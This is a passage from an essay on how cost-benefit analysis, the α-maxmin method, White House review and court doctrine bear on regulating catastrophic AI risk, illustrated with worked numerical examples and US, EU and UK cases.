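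Farber also proposes that agencies name the method they used to handle deep uncertainty and explain why they chose it. They would use shared standard scenarios where possible, as climate scientists do, so that analysts could compare results from different regulations. For AI, two agencies could then test an audit rule and a research programme against the same catastrophe scenario.

One method he favours is α-maxmin. The official picks the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decides how much weight to give each. If policies are compared by their total expected cost to society, the score is

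C = α·C_worst + (1 − α)·C_best

where α is the weight on the worst case. The lowest score wins. When α is 1, this is the maximin rule. Farber's example has two models of a policy's effects, one with expected harm of $1 billion and the other with $10 billion. With an α of 0.7, and ignoring the uncertainty within each model, the official would treat the harm as $7.3 billion.

In the worked example with testing, a charge and research, suppose the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 5%. The method then favours doing nothing if α is below 0.14, testing alone from 0.14 to 0.25, testing plus the charge from 0.25 to 0.30, and the full package above 0.30. Farber argues that politicians and the public can understand a choice about optimism more easily than a technical model. But choosing an α of 0.30 here gives the same decision as assuming a 1.57% chance of catastrophe. The method makes the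 judgement easier to see, but officials who disagree about the probability are likely to disagree about α too.

### Can speculative benefits justify anything?

The opposite worry is that a regulator could defend almost any rule by claiming it might prevent a disaster. The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016) that agencies should generally put numbers on uncertain benefits, even rough ones. Reviewers can challenge and improve a numerical estimate more easily than a general claim that the benefits are large.

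This objection is particularly serious for packages. If a law's drafters say that its ten provisions together reduce the risk of catastrophe by an unknown amount, they can defend each provision by citing that same benefit, and nobody can show that any provision is unnecessary.

Defenders of unquantified benefits reply that costs can be speculative too. A forecast that a testing rule will drive AI companies abroad may have no better evidence behind it than one that the rule will prevent a disaster. Leaving out uncertain benefits while counting uncertain costs would bias an appraisal against regulation. Farber also notes that Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes. In one form, governments buy a margin of safety whose size depends on its cost.

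Circular A-4's test of each provision partly addresses the problem with packages. Suppose a testing rule costs $20 billion and a reporting duty adds $1 billion. Even if no one can value the disaster they might prevent, the agency can ask what the reporting duty would reveal that the tests would not. If it has no convincing answer, the possibility of catastrophe justifies at most the testing rule. This approach considers speculative benefits but limits what they can justify. It still relies on honest judgement about what each provision does.

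### Review by the White House and the courts

Cost-benefit requirements could block a frontier AI rule before or after an agency adopts it. In the United States, OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews major regulations, including those with effects of at least $100 million a year. Agencies withdraw about 6% of the rules they submit, and the office formally returns fewer than 1%. The office can also press an agency to weaken a rule, but politically important rules usually get through. Many agency analyses are too superficial to influence a rule much, and some agencies write them after deciding what the rule will contain.

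The January 2025 order that brought back the 2003 circular also creates a stricter obstacle. For each new regulation, agencies must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and they must offset its costs. The offset depends only on costs, so a testing rule that costs $20 billion would need $20 billion of savings elsewhere even if everyone agreed that it would prevent $50 billion of harm. The order exempts rules on national security and foreign affairs, so an agency would have a reason to present an AI safety rule as a security measure.

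Companies challenge most major rules in court, and about 30% of challenged rules fail. Courts usually decide these cases on grounds such as whether the agency had legal authority or followed the right procedure, rather than on its economic analysis. When judges examine the analysis, they mainly ask whether the agency was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it acted without giving adequate reasons.

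In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), a federal appeals court upheld a Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule for collecting financial data, partly to help prevent future crises. The challengers complained that the agency had not put a number on that benefit, but the court replied that the law does not require agencies to "measure the immeasurable". Sunstein, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, has suggested that even a rule costing $600 million could survive without a figure for its benefits if it were meant to prevent a financial crisis. Regulators could defend a rule against AI catastrophes in a similar way.

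Other cases were less favourable to regulators. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the same court struck down a rule on shareholder voting because the agency had not adequately assessed its economic effects. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the environmental regulator had wrongly ignored costs when it decided to regulate mercury from power plants. The agency later estimated the costs at $9.6 billion a year and the measurable benefits of cutting mercury at only $4 million to $6 million a year, though it valued reductions in other pollutants at tens of billions of dollars. The Supreme Court required the agency to consider costs, but not to put a money value on every benefit.

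In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Some judges may now also examine agencies' reasoning more strictly, although the ruling does not directly change how courts review economic analysis. An agency can protect an AI rule by explaining why it could not estimate the benefits, reporting a break-even value and showing why cheaper options would be inadequate. A clear law from Congress would help more, because the agency's authority to regulate AI would probably be easier to challenge than its economic analysis.

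### One package, several budgets

Even a good appraisal can miss interactions if different bodies control the parts of a package. The AI Act's impact assessment did not compare its rules with a tax or with research funding. In 2022 the Commission proposed new AI liability rules with their own impact assessment, and in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw them. No published assessment compared each proposal alone with the two combined, so nobody tested whether liability would have allowed lighter safety rules, as Shavell's theory suggests.

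In the United States, Circular A-4 covers agencies' regulations, while Congress sets taxes and research budgets by law. Congress does not have to do a cost-benefit analysis, and its budget office mainly estimates effects on federal spending and revenue. A package that combined a testing rule, a new tax and research grants could therefore pass without an official cost-benefit analysis of the whole.

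Assessing each policy in a separate agency can lead to two opposite mistakes. If safety research and a rule requiring its use are worthwhile only together, a science ministry would reject the research and a regulator would see no reason for the rule. In the case where testing makes a charge on risky releases useless, the regulator would approve testing, worth $30 billion alone, and the tax office would approve the charge, worth $15 billion alone, even though adopting both would yield only $15 billion.

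Separate budgets also make some instruments look cheaper than they are. One measure in the Green Book is the return on public sector cost:

RPSC = (B − C_private)/C_public

where B is the total benefit, C_private the cost to companies and other private parties, and C_public the cost to public bodies. Suppose a testing rule brings £50 million of benefits, costs companies £38 million and costs the regulator £2 million. Its return is 6, although its net benefit is only £10 million. A research grant that costs the government £20 million and brings the same benefits has a return of 2.5 but a net benefit of £30 million. A ministry with little money would prefer the rule, even though society would gain more from the grant.

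HM Treasury recognises in *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* that projects such as housing and transport can complement each other. But under the Green Book, the appraisal of each project takes the wider programme's objectives as given. If a government approved a programme of AI testing, taxes and research, each agency could look for the best way to deliver its own part without asking whether that part was needed. Somebody would have to assess the whole programme, including whether each part was needed, before the government divided it up.
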